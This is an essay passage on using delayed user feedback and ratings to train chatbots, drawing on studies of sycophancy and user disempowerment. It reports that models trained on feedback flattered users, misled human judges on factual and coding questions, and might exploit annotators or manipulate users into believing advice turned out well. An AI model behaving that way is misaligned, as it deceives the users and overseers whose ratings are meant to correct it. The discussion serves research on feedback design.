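Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their reflective preferences. Milli and colleagues suggest checking whether a measure of value like theirs predicts which content people say they value. The timing and wording of the questions matter. Cheng and colleagues' participants favoured flattery even in a survey, but they answered it right after reading the reply or finishing the chat. The frank replies might have done better if the researchers had asked a month later whether the dispute was over.

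Suppose a company tests two styles of advice. Immediately afterwards, 80% of users approve of the supportive style and 70% of the frank one. A month later, the company surveys 500 people from each group, and 55% of the supportive group and 65% of the frank group are still glad of the advice. This 10-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A thousand answers are too few to train a large reward model, but enough to show that ranking the two styles by immediate approval puts them in the wrong order. The company would still have to consider whether people who did not reply would have answered differently.

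The Claude conversations offer some evidence that hindsight changes people's ratings. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that potential harm had become real, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and then feeling it was not really theirs. In cases involving actions or value judgements, the share of thumbs-up ratings was below the baseline. Some users wrote that they had instantly regretted a message. However, the method partly explains the lower share, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs for finding these cases.

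Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than the baseline, even after they seemed to have acted on those beliefs. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of supposed conspiracies. Most still believed in them, and users can't correct a rating in hindsight if they never notice the mistake.

Training on delayed feedback would have other difficulties. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so a patient can get worse even after sound medical advice. By the time the feedback arrives, the company may have replaced the model that gave the answer. Many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice will never return to report it.

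Rewarding later satisfaction could also encourage a chatbot to persuade people that its advice had turned out well. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting manipulation would be most serious in systems that optimise over long periods. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to test this properly.

### The case for trusting users

A developer who overrules users' ratings has to rely on somebody else's judgement. Suppose a woman describes how her partner treats her, the chatbot tells her firmly that this is abuse and that she should leave, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. Under Sharma and colleagues' definitions, the chatbot may be making a value judgement on her behalf, and a reward model trained to avoid such judgements would favour a more hesitant answer. But if she is in danger, the firm answer was better and her rating was right.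 She also knows far more about her situation than an annotator who reads the transcript.

Sharma and colleagues recognise this risk. They argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgements for theirs may disempower them however good its intentions. They also note that deferring to others is not always a problem, and that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer. Even so, they used a model made by Anthropic to determine which conversations counted as potentially disempowering. Cheng and colleagues face a similar difficulty. Their standard for how often an adviser should side with someone came from Reddit users and newspaper-style advice columnists, and they acknowledge that it probably reflects American norms.

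Williams and colleagues expect models to exploit paid annotators and AI judges as well as users, and cite a study in which training led models to mislead human judges on factual and coding questions. Annotators are harder to target than users, however, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it cannot single out the most susceptible 2%.

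A company also has its own interests. If users complain that its chatbot refuses too many harmless requests, it is convenient for the company to decide that the users do not know what is good for them.

The case for trusting users is strongest when the disagreement is about values. If a company checks its records and finds that a booking was never made, it can discard a thumbs-up on the response that confirmed it without imposing its values on anyone. It can do the same for code that doesn't run. But the company can't check its records to settle whether a user should have sent a message to her brother, so it has more reason to trust her rating of that advice.

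For questions like Nora's, the company could ask users in advance how frank they want the chatbot to be, and judge its answers by that standard. Users would still decide what counts as a good answer, but before they were upset. They would also need to be able to change their minds. If Nora switched off frank advice during the quarrel, the company would again have to guess whether she had reconsidered or was acting on impulse.
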